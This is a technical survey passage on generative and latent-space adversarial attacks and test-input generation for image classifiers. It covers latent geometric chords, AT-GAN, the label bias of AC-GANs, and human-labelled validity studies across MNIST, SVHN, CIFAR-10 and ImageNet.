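*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three limits of Latent-HSJA. A latent code has far fewer numbers than an image has pixels, so the search has fewer directions to try and may stall. Encoding a photograph loses fine texture and can change what the picture shows. A generator that makes faces can't be used for other subjects.

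Their remedy is to add only the difference between two decoded images to the original photograph $x_0$:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s),$$

where $z_s$ is the code of $x_0$. If the search has not moved, the last two terms cancel and the photograph is untouched. The formula keeps the change made by the search and drops the error made by the encoder, which Zhao and colleagues' method leaves in. Khine and colleagues use an autoencoder trained on ImageNet instead of a GAN, so the method is not tied to faces.

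A drawback is that the final image no longer comes from the generator, so it looks natural only because the change is small. The method is close to a pixel attack whose patterns come from a decoder.

They also argue that the method doubles the dimensions available to the search, from $k$ to as many as $2k$. But their proof gives an upper limit on the dimension of the set of all differences between two generated images. For any one photograph, $z_s$ is fixed and only $z$ varies. Adding the constant $x_0 - G(z_s)$ shifts the generated images without giving the search any new dimensions, so the better results must have another cause.

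In a test on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, a chosen wrong class and 10,000 queries, the new method's changes had an average straight-line size of 12.8. Khine and colleagues describe this as a sixfold reduction, which is true compared with one of the pixel attacks, whose changes averaged 77.9. HopSkipJump, the better rival, averaged 21.6, so the gain over it is less than twofold. When any wrong class would do, some pixel attacks made smaller changes than the new method.

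On the 307-celebrity task, LPIPS after 10,000 queries was 0.003, compared with 0.053 for Latent-HSJA. On the female-or-male task, Latent-HSJA did better at 1,000 queries, with 0.052 against 0.111. Na and colleagues published the Latent-HSJA figures, which already leave out the encoder's errors. Those errors therefore can't be the reason Latent-HSJA stops improving, though Khine and colleagues suggest they are.

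### Retraining the generator

All these searches begin again for each new image or batch. AT-GAN, by Wang and colleagues, moves the work into training. They first train a conditional generator $g$ in the usual way, then copy it and train the copy $g'$ to fool one particular classifier. For an intended class $y$ and a wrong class $y_t$, the second round of training minimises

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log f(y_t \mid g'(z, y))\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_z\,\|g(z, y) + \rho - g'(z, y)\|_2,$$

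where $\rho$ is limited random noise. The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. The second keeps each new image close to the one the original generator makes from the same code. After that, any random code should give an adversarial image in a single pass, without further access to the classifier.

Once trained, AT-GAN generated 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, while Song and colleagues' search took at least 2.5 minutes. This comparison leaves out AT-GAN's second round of training, which has to be repeated for each new classifier. If that training took an hour, the search could have made up to 24,000 images in the same time, so AT-GAN saves time only for someone who wants a great many images against the same classifier.

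Wang and colleagues' method fooled the 16 MNIST classifiers with between 90.0% and 99.9% of its images, and did better than the gradient search on every one. They judge their examples slightly more realistic than those from the search. Turning a 7 into a 1 would also satisfy the first term of the method's objective, and only the second term penalizes that change.

They claim to prove that the images are as diverse as real data. They argue that if every new image lies within $\epsilon$ of the old image from the same code, the two distributions become the same as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. But at that limit the new generator produces the same images as the original, so it fools the classifier no more often. The proof also assumes that if the images are close, the distributions are close under a divergence that depends on overlap. This fails for Arjovsky and colleagues' example of two parallel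 line segments, where the divergence is infinite for any nonzero gap.

The AT-GAN paper also maps 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, and AT-GAN's classes stay as separate as those of the real images while the other attacks' classes mix. This is some evidence that AT-GAN's images match their intended labels. It is weaker evidence of variety, because a generator that made only a few kinds of 7 could also produce a tidy cluster. The search gets some variety from its random starting points and the penalty for moving away from them, but nobody has measured which of the two methods covers more of the possible mistakes.

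The table compares these methods with the two founding ones. Search effort is in different units because the papers measure it differently, and the query counts for ring search and the two evolutionary methods are calculated from their settings or totals.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Starting point | Cost | Check on what the image shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring search (Zhao and colleagues) | label | real image | about 620,000 queries per image | closeness of codes; small pilot study that did not ask for the class |
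| Gradient search (Song and colleagues) | gradients | random code | 100 to 500 steps per attempt | majority vote of five people |
| Pair search (Jalal and colleagues) | gradients | two codes | 10,000 steps on CelebA | closeness of the two images |
| Evolution, classifier as filter (Clare and Correia) | confidences, for sorting only | random codes | about 65 images per candidate | discriminator's loss; selected examples |
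| Evolution, classifier in the fitness (Nesmachnow and Toutouh) | confidences | random codes | with $F_2$, about 3 queries per mislabelled image on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10 | the researchers' own statement |
| Latent-HSJA (Na and colleagues) | label | two real images | up to 20,000 queries per image | closeness of codes; automatic similarity scores |
| Latent geometric chords (Khine and colleagues) | label | real image, plus a second one for a chosen wrong class | 1,000 to 10,000 queries per image | small change to the photograph; automatic similarity scores |
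| AT-GAN (Wang and colleagues) | gradients in training, none afterwards | random code | 0.0002 seconds per image after training | closeness to the original generator's image |

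## When the classifier rejects the intended label, which network is wrong?

Either network can be wrong. The classifier may have misclassified a thin seven, or the generator may have drawn a one when given the label seven. Which is more likely depends on how reliable each network is, and if the classifier is very good, the generator may well be at fault.

### The share of disagreements that are real errors

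Suppose a generator makes images from random codes, without any search. Let $g$ be its error rate, the share of its images that do not show the intended class. (This $g$ is a number, not the generator function $g(z, y)$.) Among the images that do show the intended class, let $e$ be the share that the classifier mislabels.

The generator draws the right class and the classifier mislabels it in a share $(1-g)e$ of all images. The generator draws something else in a share $g$. Assume that the classifier never gives one of those wrong images the intended label, so that every one of them produces a disagreement. The share of disagreements that are real classifier errors is then

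$$\frac{(1-g)\,e}{(1-g)\,e + g}.$$

For 10,000 images, three cases look like this:

| Generator's error rate $g$ | Classifier's error rate $e$ | Wrong images | Correct images that the classifier mislabels | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 100 | 990 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |

The share of disagreements that are classifier errors depends almost entirely on the ratio of the generator's error rate, $g$, to the classifier's, $e$. If the classifier mislabels 1% of correct images, nine in ten disagreements are classifier errors only if the generator draws the wrong thing about once in 900 images.

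The assumption about wrong images is slightly pessimistic, because a classifier has to give even a meaningless smudge some label, and that label will sometimes be the intended one. If the classifier rejected only half of the wrong images, the 50% in the middle row would rise to 66%.

This fits the baseline that Dunn and colleagues measured for an ordinary GAN, where people saw the intended digit in 66% of the disagreements with Kolter and Wong's certified network. The formula gives the same figure if the generator is wrong 1% of the time and the classifier 2%. Nobody measured those two rates, but they illustrate how a generator can be 99% reliable and still account for a third of the apparent failures.

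### What changes when a search chooses the images

A search moves a code until the classifier's answer changes, rather than drawing images at random, so its result depends on which kind of failure lies nearer the starting code. Suppose a code generates a clear 7, thinning the stroke makes the classifier answer 1 at a distance of 0.4, and moving in another direction removes the top bar at 0.9. Zhao and colleagues' ring search would return the thin 7, a real classifier error. If retraining makes the classifier read thin 7s correctly out to a distance of 1.2, the same search returns the image at 0.9, which is a 1 that the classifier labels correctly.

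A search can therefore find generator failures even when $g$ is low. A generator might fail on only one random code in 10,000 and still have a failure within reach of most starting points. A search can also do better than random sampling if it raises the classifier's error rate more than the generator's. This seems to have happened on MNIST when Dunn and colleagues retrained their GAN to fool the certified network while still penalising unrealistic images. The share of fooling digits in which people saw the intended class rose from 66% to 80%, and from 58% to 80% for attacks aimed at a chosen wrong digit.

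Better classifiers make the search harder, as the retrained classifier in the example suggests. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, tested this with two versions of the same digit classifier, one 99.11% accurate and the other 84.34%. Their search uses no GAN; it converts a handwritten digit into a vector drawing and moves the control points of its curves. They showed people 90 misclassified images from each version. People read 21 of the better classifier's images as a different digit from the starting one, compared with 8 of the weaker classifier's ($p = 0.014$).

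Riccio and Tonella call these images invalid, but their workers had to pick a digit from 0 to 9, so the answers show only that the images were not label-preserving. Only one person judged each image, and some of the 29 may be mistakes. But the workers' confidence ratings fit the same pattern. On a scale from −2 to 2, they averaged 1.52 for the recognisable images from the weaker classifier and 0.46 for those from the better one.

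Dunn and colleagues found a similar pattern with a GAN. People saw the intended digit in 90% of the images that fooled an ordinary network and in 80% of those that fooled the certified one. The certified network, their harder target, resists pixel changes, which is not the same as being more accurate.

### Is the classifier the more fragile network?

Song and colleagues argue that the classifier is still the more likely culprit. Their argument has four steps:

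1. A linear function with few inputs and many outputs is hard to disturb. Small changes to its inputs produce only small average changes in its outputs.
2. Neural networks behave similarly, because near any given input a network is roughly linear.
3. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs.
4. The generator should therefore be steadier than the classifier, so when a small move in the code makes them disagree, the classifier has probably made the mistake.

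They prove a proposition in support of the first step. Let $W$ be a random matrix that turns $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs into $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs. Its entries are independent of one another, and none is larger than $K$ in size. Change every input by at most $\epsilon$. Then, with probability $1 - \delta$,

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}} \max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|Wv\|_1 \;\le\; \epsilon K n_{\text{in}} + 4\epsilon K \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{in}}\,(n_{\text{in}} \log 2 + \log \frac{1}{\delta})}{n_{\text{out}}}}.$$

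The left side is the largest average change in the outputs that any allowed change $v$ can cause. The right side shrinks when there are fewer inputs or more outputs.

But the second term on the right is unnecessary. Each output is a weighted sum of $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs, and each input can shift that sum by at most $\epsilon K$, so no output can move by more than $\epsilon K n_{\text{in}}$, which is already the first term. This holds for any matrix with bounded entries, independent or not. With $\delta$ at 1%, the proposition's bound on the average change is about $144\,\epsilon K$ for a generator with 128 inputs and 784 outputs, but the true maximum is $128\,\epsilon K$. For a classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the bound is $1{,}613\,\epsilon K$ and the true maximum is $784\,\epsilon K$. The number of outputs appears only in the unnecessary term, so the proposition does not show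 that having many outputs makes a function steadier.

The intuition has some merit when the entries are independent. Suppose every weight is $K$ or $-K$ at random. With one output, we can choose the sign of each input change to match its weight, and the output moves by $\epsilon K n_{\text{in}}$. With two outputs, the best signs for one match the other's weights on only about half of the inputs, and the largest average change is about half as big. With 128 inputs and a very large number of outputs, the largest average change falls to about $9\,\epsilon K$.

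A generator's outputs lack this independence because neighbouring pixels belong to the same stroke, and changing the number in the latent code that controls slant moves them all together. A thousand outputs that respond in the same way offer no more protection than one. Song and colleagues assume that the slopes of real networks are independent but don't test this, and they say they have not proved the nonlinear case.

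There are other gaps between the proposition and the conclusion. The proposition gives upper limits on how much each network's output can change, and a higher limit for the classifier doesn't mean that its output actually changes more. The comparison also needs $\epsilon$ and $K$ to mean the same thing for both networks, although one receives latent codes and the other pixels. Finally, the classifier's worst case may be a fine speckle that the generator cannot produce, so a search of the latent space would never find it.

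Average pixel change is also a poor measure of whether the class has changed. Erasing a 15-pixel top bar can turn an MNIST 7 into a 1, but it changes the average pixel by only about 0.02.

The conclusion may still be right for Song and colleagues' images, since people saw the intended class in most of them. But the same argument would apply to any kind of picture, and it fails for some other latent searches. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested a latent search on house numbers, and it usually changed the digit. The way an AC-GAN is trained gives a more specific reason to trust its labels.

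### Why AC-GANs avoid class boundaries

The classification term in an AC-GAN's training loss, $-\log a(y \mid g(z, y))$, is close to zero for an obvious 7. For an image that could equally be a 7 or a 1, the term is 0.69, even if the image is a perfect copy of a training image. The generator can therefore lower its total loss by making fewer ambiguous images.

Shu (2017) used an artificial two-class dataset to test how strong this effect is. Class A contains zeros and ones, and class B contains zeros and twos, with zeros making up half of all images. Nobody can tell which class a zero came from, so every zero sits exactly on the boundary. A plain GAN learned to generate all three digits. As Shu raised the weight on the classification term, the AC-GAN generated fewer zeros, and almost none at weights above 2.

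We can work out how much of this comes from the objective itself. Let $q$ be the share of zeros that the generator draws, and suppose the discriminator is perfect and the auxiliary classifier gives every zero a confidence of one half. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the classification term, the best value of $q$ satisfies

$$\frac{q\,(1.5 - q)}{(0.5 + q)(1 - q)} = 2^{-\lambda}.$$

This gives the correct share of 50% at $\lambda = 0$, but only 22% at $\lambda = 1$ and about 10% at $\lambda = 2$. So even a perfectly trained AC-GAN would leave out most of the zeros, and the one Shu trained left out even more.

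The effect also appears with ordinary digits. Shu found that an AC-GAN trained on MNIST never generated a 1 with serifs, probably because the added strokes make it look more like a 2 or a 7. *AC-GAN Learns a Biased Distribution*, by Shu, Bui and Ermon, compares generated and real digits by Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier labels confidently and that cover the classes evenly. The AC-GAN's digits scored 9.94 and the real ones 9.80, so by this measure the generated digits were easier to recognise. Shu and Ermon also co-wrote the paper that introduced Song and colleagues' attack.

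In *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019) found a second form of the bias, which would remain even if the generator drew every kind of image in the right proportion. If an image is labelled 7 in 60% of cases in the real data and 1 in 40%, a faithful generator would draw it under both labels in those proportions, with an average loss of $-0.6\log 0.6 - 0.4\log 0.4 = 0.67$. Drawing it only under the label 7 gives a loss of $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$, so the generator does better by never drawing it as a 1. Gong and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when every image is given the label to which the auxiliary classifier assigns the highest probability, which keeps each class on its own side of that classifier's boundary.

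They trace the problem to a missing term. Write $P$ for the distribution of real images and labels, $Q$ for that of generated ones and $Q^c$ for the auxiliary classifier's predictions. The average classification cost of the generated images is

$$H_Q(Y \mid X) + \mathrm{KL}(Q_{Y \mid X} \,\|\, Q^c_{Y \mid X}).$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how far the generator's labels are from the auxiliary classifier's predictions, and training ought to reduce it. Training also reduces the conditional entropy $H_Q(Y \mid X)$, the uncertainty that remains about the label once we see the image, and this removes the ambiguous cases. Gong and colleagues cancel the entropy by adding a second auxiliary classifier that learns only from generated images and that the generator is trained to confuse. On Shu's zeros, ones and twos, the zeros stayed at about half with their GAN, whatever the weight. *Unbiased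 Auxiliary Classifier GANs with MINE* (2020) gives the same diagnosis but estimates the missing term differently.

Hou, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier*, analysed the version in which the auxiliary classifier learns only from real images, as in Song and colleagues' formula. They show that with the best possible auxiliary classifier, the generator's classification term amounts to minimising

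$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_{X,Y} \,\|\, P_{X,Y}) - \mathrm{KL}(Q_X \,\|\, P_X) + H_Q(Y \mid X).$$

The first part brings generated image-label pairs closer to real pairs. The middle part has a minus sign, so it pushes the generated images as a whole away from the real ones, and the critic has to counteract it. The last part is the entropy again. Hou and colleagues point out that a second auxiliary classifier removes the entropy but leaves the middle part in place. They propose a single classifier that also learns to tell real sevens from generated ones.

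Dinh, Seo and colleagues (2022) prove in *Improved Input Reprogramming for GAN Conditioning* that, for some simple generators, AC-GAN training can get stuck on a wrong distribution even when the two classes do not overlap.

### Cleaner labels, but fewer hard images

The bias partly helps a search that relies on the generator's label, because a generator that keeps away from class boundaries should less often draw a one when asked for a seven. Other ways of training on labels can do worse. *Rebooting ACGAN* (Kang, Shim and colleagues, 2021) reports that the loss used in ContraGAN, a rival design, tends to produce images of unintended classes. The paper also describes the AC-GAN's usual weakness as producing images that are easy to classify but not varied.

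The lost variety matters to a tester because it includes images that are easy for people to read but hard for classifiers. The generator avoids images near the auxiliary classifier's decision boundary, even though people may find those images clear. For example, people can easily read a 1 with serifs, and it is the kind of digit a tester would want to try on a classifier.

The bias can therefore lower both error rates in the formula. Suppose it cuts the generator's error rate $g$ from 2% to 1% and, by removing hard images, cuts the classifier's error rate $e$ by the same amount. About half of the disagreements are still real classifier errors, but the number of these errors in 10,000 random images drops from 196 to 99.

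A search can recover some of them by moving to unusual codes, but Song and colleagues' penalty keeps the search near a random starting code. The bias might also help explain why the digit 1 did so badly when people labeled their images. If their generator could not draw a serif, the search had one fewer harmless way to change a 1. This is a guess, since Shu trained a different AC-GAN.

### Can the auxiliary classifier check the labels?

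It would be convenient to let the auxiliary classifier do the checking, and to keep only the images that it assigns to the intended class. Suppose the check accepts a share $s$ of the real classifier errors and a share $t$ of the generator's mistakes. The share of real errors among the images that pass is

$$\frac{(1-g)\,e\,s}{(1-g)\,e\,s + g\,t}.$$

With $g$ at 10% and $e$ at 1%, an independent check that accepted 95% of the real errors and only 10% of the generator's mistakes would raise the share of real errors from 8% to 46%.

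But the generator was trained to make images that the auxiliary classifier accepts, which makes $t$ high, and the two classifiers may misclassify the same hard images, which makes $s$ low. If the auxiliary classifier accepted 80% of the generator's mistakes and only 50% of the real errors, the check would reduce the share of real errors. With both error rates at 1%, that share would fall from 50% to 38%.

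Song and colleagues included the auxiliary classifier in the search's loss for house numbers and faces, which adds a further problem. The search can lower this loss by finding an image of a 7 that the target classifier labels as a 1, but also by finding an image of a 1 that the auxiliary classifier labels as a 7.

Screening with the target classifier has not removed the need for human review either. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) mixed the codes of two classes until the target classifier's label changed. They required the classifier to label the starting image correctly and confidently, and the final image to stay similar to the starting one. In their runs without truncation, reviewers accepted only 44% of the screened MNIST images and 52% of the screened CIFAR-10 images.

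Another kind of automatic check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. If the rebuilt image is poor, the original was probably unlike the training data. Riccio and Tonella compared two such checks with the judgments of 220 people and found 78% agreement on whether an image belonged to the task. Both checks accepted every ImageNet picture, including some in which people saw no real object. Neither tests whether the image matches its intended label, so a perfect 1 passes even if the label was 7. For this reason, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) left such checks out and used 364 human judges instead.

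Better filters exist, but the formula implies that they must let very few mislabelled images through. *VLTest* (2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures, and filters out altered pictures for which the right answer has changed. The right answer had changed for 13.5% of the altered pictures before filtering, and for 4.6% of those kept afterwards. If a classifier with a 1% error rate were tested on images with the same rates of wrong labels, filtering would raise the share of real errors among its apparent failures from 6% to only 17%.

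A filter can still save people work. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes a classifier that compares an altered image with its original, sends the pair to a person whenever its confidence is too low, and retrains throughout the process. Images generated from scratch have no original. The closest substitute is the image generated from the random starting code, and a person would have to check its label too.

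Labeling a sample of the images is enough if the aim is only to learn how far to trust a batch. A reliable majority vote on each of 100 randomly chosen disagreements would estimate the share of real errors to within about ten percentage points, even if $g$ and $e$ are unknown.

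## Why did the images become less convincing on harder datasets?

The main reason is probably the quality of the generators, since a search can return only images that its generator can produce. In 2018, GANs generated digits well, the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 less well, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet badly. The way a search moves through the latent codes also matters. On house numbers, people often disagree even about photographs with only slight noise added.

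### What the generator has to learn

Every MNIST digit is grey and centred on a black background, so a generator has little to learn besides the shapes of strokes. In SVHN, the colours of the digit and the background both vary, and neighbouring digits sometimes appear, so a generator given the label 5 has to make the 5 the main digit. CIFAR-10 pictures are the same size as SVHN's, 32 by 32 pixels, but a dog can face any way, in any light, against any background. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and classifiers usually take its photographs at about 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers compared with MNIST's 784.

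Errors of arrangement also matter more on harder datasets. People can still recognize a 7 with a wobbly stem, but they won't see a dog if the fur, ears and legs are in the wrong places. Riccio and Tonella found ImageNet pictures produced by search that had realistic details but looked to people like "an incoherent patch of disparate elements".

### How good were the GANs of 2018?

Researchers at the time mostly compared GANs by Inception score, which uses the answers of Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet:

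$$\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}[\mathrm{KL}(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y))]\big).$$

Here $x$ is a generated image, $p(y \mid x)$ is the list of Inception's confidences for that image, and $p(y)$ is the average of those lists over all the images. If Inception gives one class full confidence for every image and the images cover ten classes evenly, the score is 10. A generator that produces only five of the ten classes, but perfectly, scores 5. So does one that covers all ten but makes every image look equally like two of them. The score therefore can't distinguish missing variety from unclear images. It also doesn't depend on the label given to the generator, so a GAN that produced a cat for every "dog" label and a dog for every "cat" label would score the same as one that got both right.

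The table gives CIFAR-10 scores for generators that use class labels. The first three come from a comparison by Gulrajani and colleagues, and the rest from Kang and colleagues.

| Images | Inception score |
|---|---|
| DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN | 6.58 |
| AC-GAN, as first published | 8.25 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 8.42 |
| BigGAN, as first published | 9.22 |
| AC-GAN training with BigGAN's network | 9.84 |
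| Kang and colleagues' improved AC-GAN, with extra image augmentation | 10.22 |
| Real photographs | 11.54 |

Real photographs score above 10 because Inception sorts images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, not CIFAR-10's ten. Song and colleagues mainly followed the design in the third row, so a CIFAR-10 version of their generator might have scored around 8.4, well below real photographs. The same kind of training reached 9.84 with a newer network, which suggests that the auxiliary classifier didn't limit the early AC-GANs on ten classes. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. For example, Kang and colleagues got 9.81 when they trained BigGAN themselves.

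The auxiliary classifier became a problem with more classes. Kang and colleagues tested it on BigGAN's network using the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of Inception's features for real and generated images. A lower distance is better, and the measure is more sensitive to missing variety than the Inception score. Adding the auxiliary classifier to a GAN without labels improved the distance from 12.21 to 8.45 on CIFAR-10, but worsened it from 76.15 to 96.04 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

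They trace this to the gradient for the auxiliary classifier's weights. For the weights $w_k$ of class $k$, with $N$ images in a batch, it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y_i = k] - p_{i,k}\big),$$

where $F(x_i)$ is the vector of features of image $i$, $p_{i,k}$ is the confidence that it shows class $k$, and the indicator is 1 if that is its true class and 0 otherwise. An image whose true class gets a confidence of 0.99 adds only 1% of its feature vector to the sum for that class. At a confidence of 0.01, it adds 99%, and nothing limits how long the vector can grow. With many classes, the classifier makes more low-confidence mistakes early in training, and the gradients can become large enough to upset the balance with the discriminator. Training then concentrates on telling the classes apart and neglects realism. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 prevented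 this collapse.

Even when an AC-GAN trains successfully, its images may be less varied. On the full ImageNet, with the same batch size, Kang and colleagues' AC-GAN had a better Inception score than BigGAN (62.99 against 43.97) but a worse Fréchet distance (26.35 against 16.36). This pattern is consistent with the bias towards easily classified images described earlier. Real photographs had an Inception score of 173.33, so both models' images were far from realistic.

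### ImageNet in a hundred parts

In the original AC-GAN work, Odena and colleagues divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into groups of ten and trained a separate AC-GAN on each group. When they trained a network of the same size on more classes, it began to produce near-copies of a few images. They had no well-supported explanation for this, and found no conclusive evidence that it mattered which classes they grouped together.

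They also measured how often Inception gave a generated image its intended label, which is more relevant to a search. At 128 by 128 pixels, it did so for 10.1% of the AC-GANs' images and 81% of real training photographs. Guessing would give 0.1%, so the images did contain some information about the class. But if most of a generator's images fail this test before any search begins, the error-share formula implies that a disagreement between the intended label and the target classifier's prediction reveals very little about the classifier. Some of the images that failed may still have been recognisable to people.

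To measure variety, Odena and colleagues compared 100 random pairs of images within each class, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.18 for generated images and 0.05 for real ones. In 84.7% of the classes, the generated images were more varied than the real images in the least varied class, which is an easy standard to meet. Of the remaining classes, 74% had at most 1% of their images recognised as the intended class. Poor variety and poor quality therefore tended to occur together.

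### CIFAR-10 before anyone labelled the results

Some researchers attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with generative networks in 2018 and 2019, but they trained networks to make adversarial images instead of searching a fixed generator's codes. *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018) retrains a conditional GAN for each target classifier. According to the paper, image quality depends heavily on the underlying GAN, and acceptable images will probably need a combination of training techniques. *AdvGAN++* (2019) trains a generator that converts an image's latent features directly into an adversarial version of it. The results of these two methods therefore don't show how well a CIFAR-10 image keeps its class during a latent search. Nesmachnow and Toutouh later reported 75% for an evolutionary search on CIFAR-10, but that figure counts only the classifier's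 answers.

### One search, three kinds of generator

Human labels for such a search are available from *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, by Maryam, Biagiola, Stocco and Riccio, which appeared at the software-testing conference ICST in April 2025. They ran one genetic search over a variational autoencoder, a conditional GAN and Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes images from text prompts. The autoencoder started from real test images, and the other two from random codes with a label or a prompt. For each generator and task, the search worked as follows:

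1. Make 100 starting images and discard any that the classifier already mislabels.
2. For each one left, add random noise to its code to get a population of 25 codes.
3. Score each code by the classifier's confidence in the intended class minus its highest confidence in any other class.
4. If a score is below zero, the classifier is wrong, so return the lowest-scoring image and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the ten best codes, combine and alter them to refill the population, and return to step 3, for up to 250 generations.

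Maryam and colleagues tried two starting sizes for the random changes, one ten times as large as the other. Whenever a generation brought no improvement, the program doubled the size of the changes. It also kept every number in a code within the range seen for that generator.

Mechanical Turk workers then labelled the images that had fooled the classifier. The study used 364 assessors, two for each image, who could choose a class or answer that the image did not belong to the task. At the larger step, the GAN's results were:

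| Task | Starting images kept | Fooled the classifier | Valid | Label-preserving | Label-preserving, as a share of fooling images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| SVHN | 84 | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69 | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 85 | 85 | 71 | 23 | 27% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 99 | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |

On CIFAR-10, people agreed that they saw the intended class in only 5 of the 69 apparent classifier errors. The smaller step gave a similar result, 4 of 46. The fall from MNIST to SVHN is too large to be chance, but the further fall to CIFAR-10 is borderline with samples of this size.

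The two middle columns show that from MNIST to SVHN, the share of images that were valid fell from 70% to 36%, while the share of valid images that kept their label fell only from 63% to 50%. From SVHN to CIFAR-10, validity hardly changed, but the share of valid images that kept their label fell to 23%. The other 17 of the 22 valid CIFAR-10 images showed something other than what the GAN was meant to generate.

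The other two generators followed different patterns. Each cell gives the number of label-preserving images out of those that fooled the classifier, again at the larger step.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
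| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model produced about seven times as many label-preserving images as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but did worse than the GAN on both sets of digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion was at a disadvantage on MNIST because it was originally trained on colour images.

### Why the datasets are not directly comparable

Maryam and colleagues trained a small convolutional GAN with a code of 100 numbers for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, but used BigGAN for ImageNet. The small GAN is from the same family as the DCGAN that scored 6.58 on CIFAR-10. It took seven and a half hours to train on CIFAR-10, while they list 15 days for BigGAN. The switch to BigGAN probably explains much of the recovery on ImageNet. The 5 of 69 result came from a weaker kind of generator than the best available in 2018.

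The ImageNet rows cover only two of the 1,000 classes, and assessors had different options for these images. They could pick the expected class, one of eight common wrong answers, "another real-world object" or no object at all. If any recognisable object counted as valid, an ImageNet image could pass much more easily than a digit could.

Comparing the GAN with the diffusion model is harder still. Stable Diffusion came pretrained on far more images than the GANs had seen, and Maryam and colleagues then trained it further on the test tasks, using only the two chosen classes for ImageNet. Its seven-to-one advantage on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the extra data as much as from the way diffusion models work. The diffusion model was also much slower, taking 1.9 seconds to generate an image, compared with less than 2 milliseconds for the GAN. An average successful CIFAR-10 search therefore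 needed about 11 minutes of image generation with the diffusion model and about one second with the GAN.

Maryam and colleagues also counted images more strictly than earlier studies did. When their two assessors disagreed about an image, they counted it as neither valid nor invalid but still included it in the total number of fooling images, so it lowered the validity rate as much as an unrecognisable image. An image that 70% of people read as a 7 would usually pass a majority vote of five, but two assessors would both choose 7 only 49% of the time. This may help explain why only 44% of the MNIST images were label-preserving, compared with about 85% or more in Song and colleagues' study.

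The classifiers were also less accurate on the harder datasets, falling from 99.46% on MNIST to 95.20% on SVHN, 86.38% on CIFAR-10 and 75.00% on ImageNet. This probably doesn't explain the decline, because a less accurate classifier should be easier to fool before the image changes class. At the larger step, the GAN search needed an average of 107 generations on MNIST and only 26 on CIFAR-10, yet CIFAR-10 had the lowest share of label-preserving images.

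### The same generator with a different search

Riccio and Tonella compared five tools that make images in different ways. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter the pixels of real images. DeepJanus redraws digits as curves. Sinvad adds noise to latent codes, and Feature Perturbations changes values inside the generator. The intended class was always "5" for digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. 220 people judged the images, again with two people judging each image.

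Automated checks accepted 84% of the images, but many no longer showed the intended class. The table gives the number of images that both assessors judged to be valid and to show the intended class, calculated from the paper's percentages and counts.

| Tool | MNIST (of 100) | SVHN (of 100) | ImageNet (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, pixels | 69 | 41 | 17 |
| DLFuzz, pixels | 98 | 35 | 19 |
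| DeepJanus, curves | 89 | 4 | not tested |
| Sinvad, latent codes | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Feature Perturbations, inner layers of a GAN | 50 | 28 | 20 |

Sinvad and Feature Perturbations both used BigGAN for the pizzas. Sinvad kept the intended class in 5 of 20 images, and Feature Perturbations kept it in all 20. The samples are small, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, and the quality of the generator can't explain it. Riccio and Tonella think Sinvad did worse because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training.

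Much of the low score on SVHN probably comes from another problem, the difficulty of reading small house numbers. DLFuzz mostly adds slight noise to real photographs, so its images should keep their labels. Nearly all of them did on MNIST, but only 35 of 100 passed on SVHN. The two assessors agreed on whether an image was valid in 73 cases and accepted 70 of those images, but in half of the 70 they did not see the labelled digit. Feature Perturbations did almost as well with wholly generated images, at 28 of 100. Some of DLFuzz's changes may have added up to more than slight noise, and a search for mistakes may tend to select photographs that were already hard to read.

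### Which causes can the evidence separate?

An image found by the search can fail for four reasons: the generator produces poor images, its images lack variety, it produces the wrong class, or people can't agree on the class even in real images.

People's labels identify the wrong-class images most clearly. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the GAN's 69 images were of the wrong class. Another 47 were either unrecognisable or disputed, but the published counts do not separate the two.

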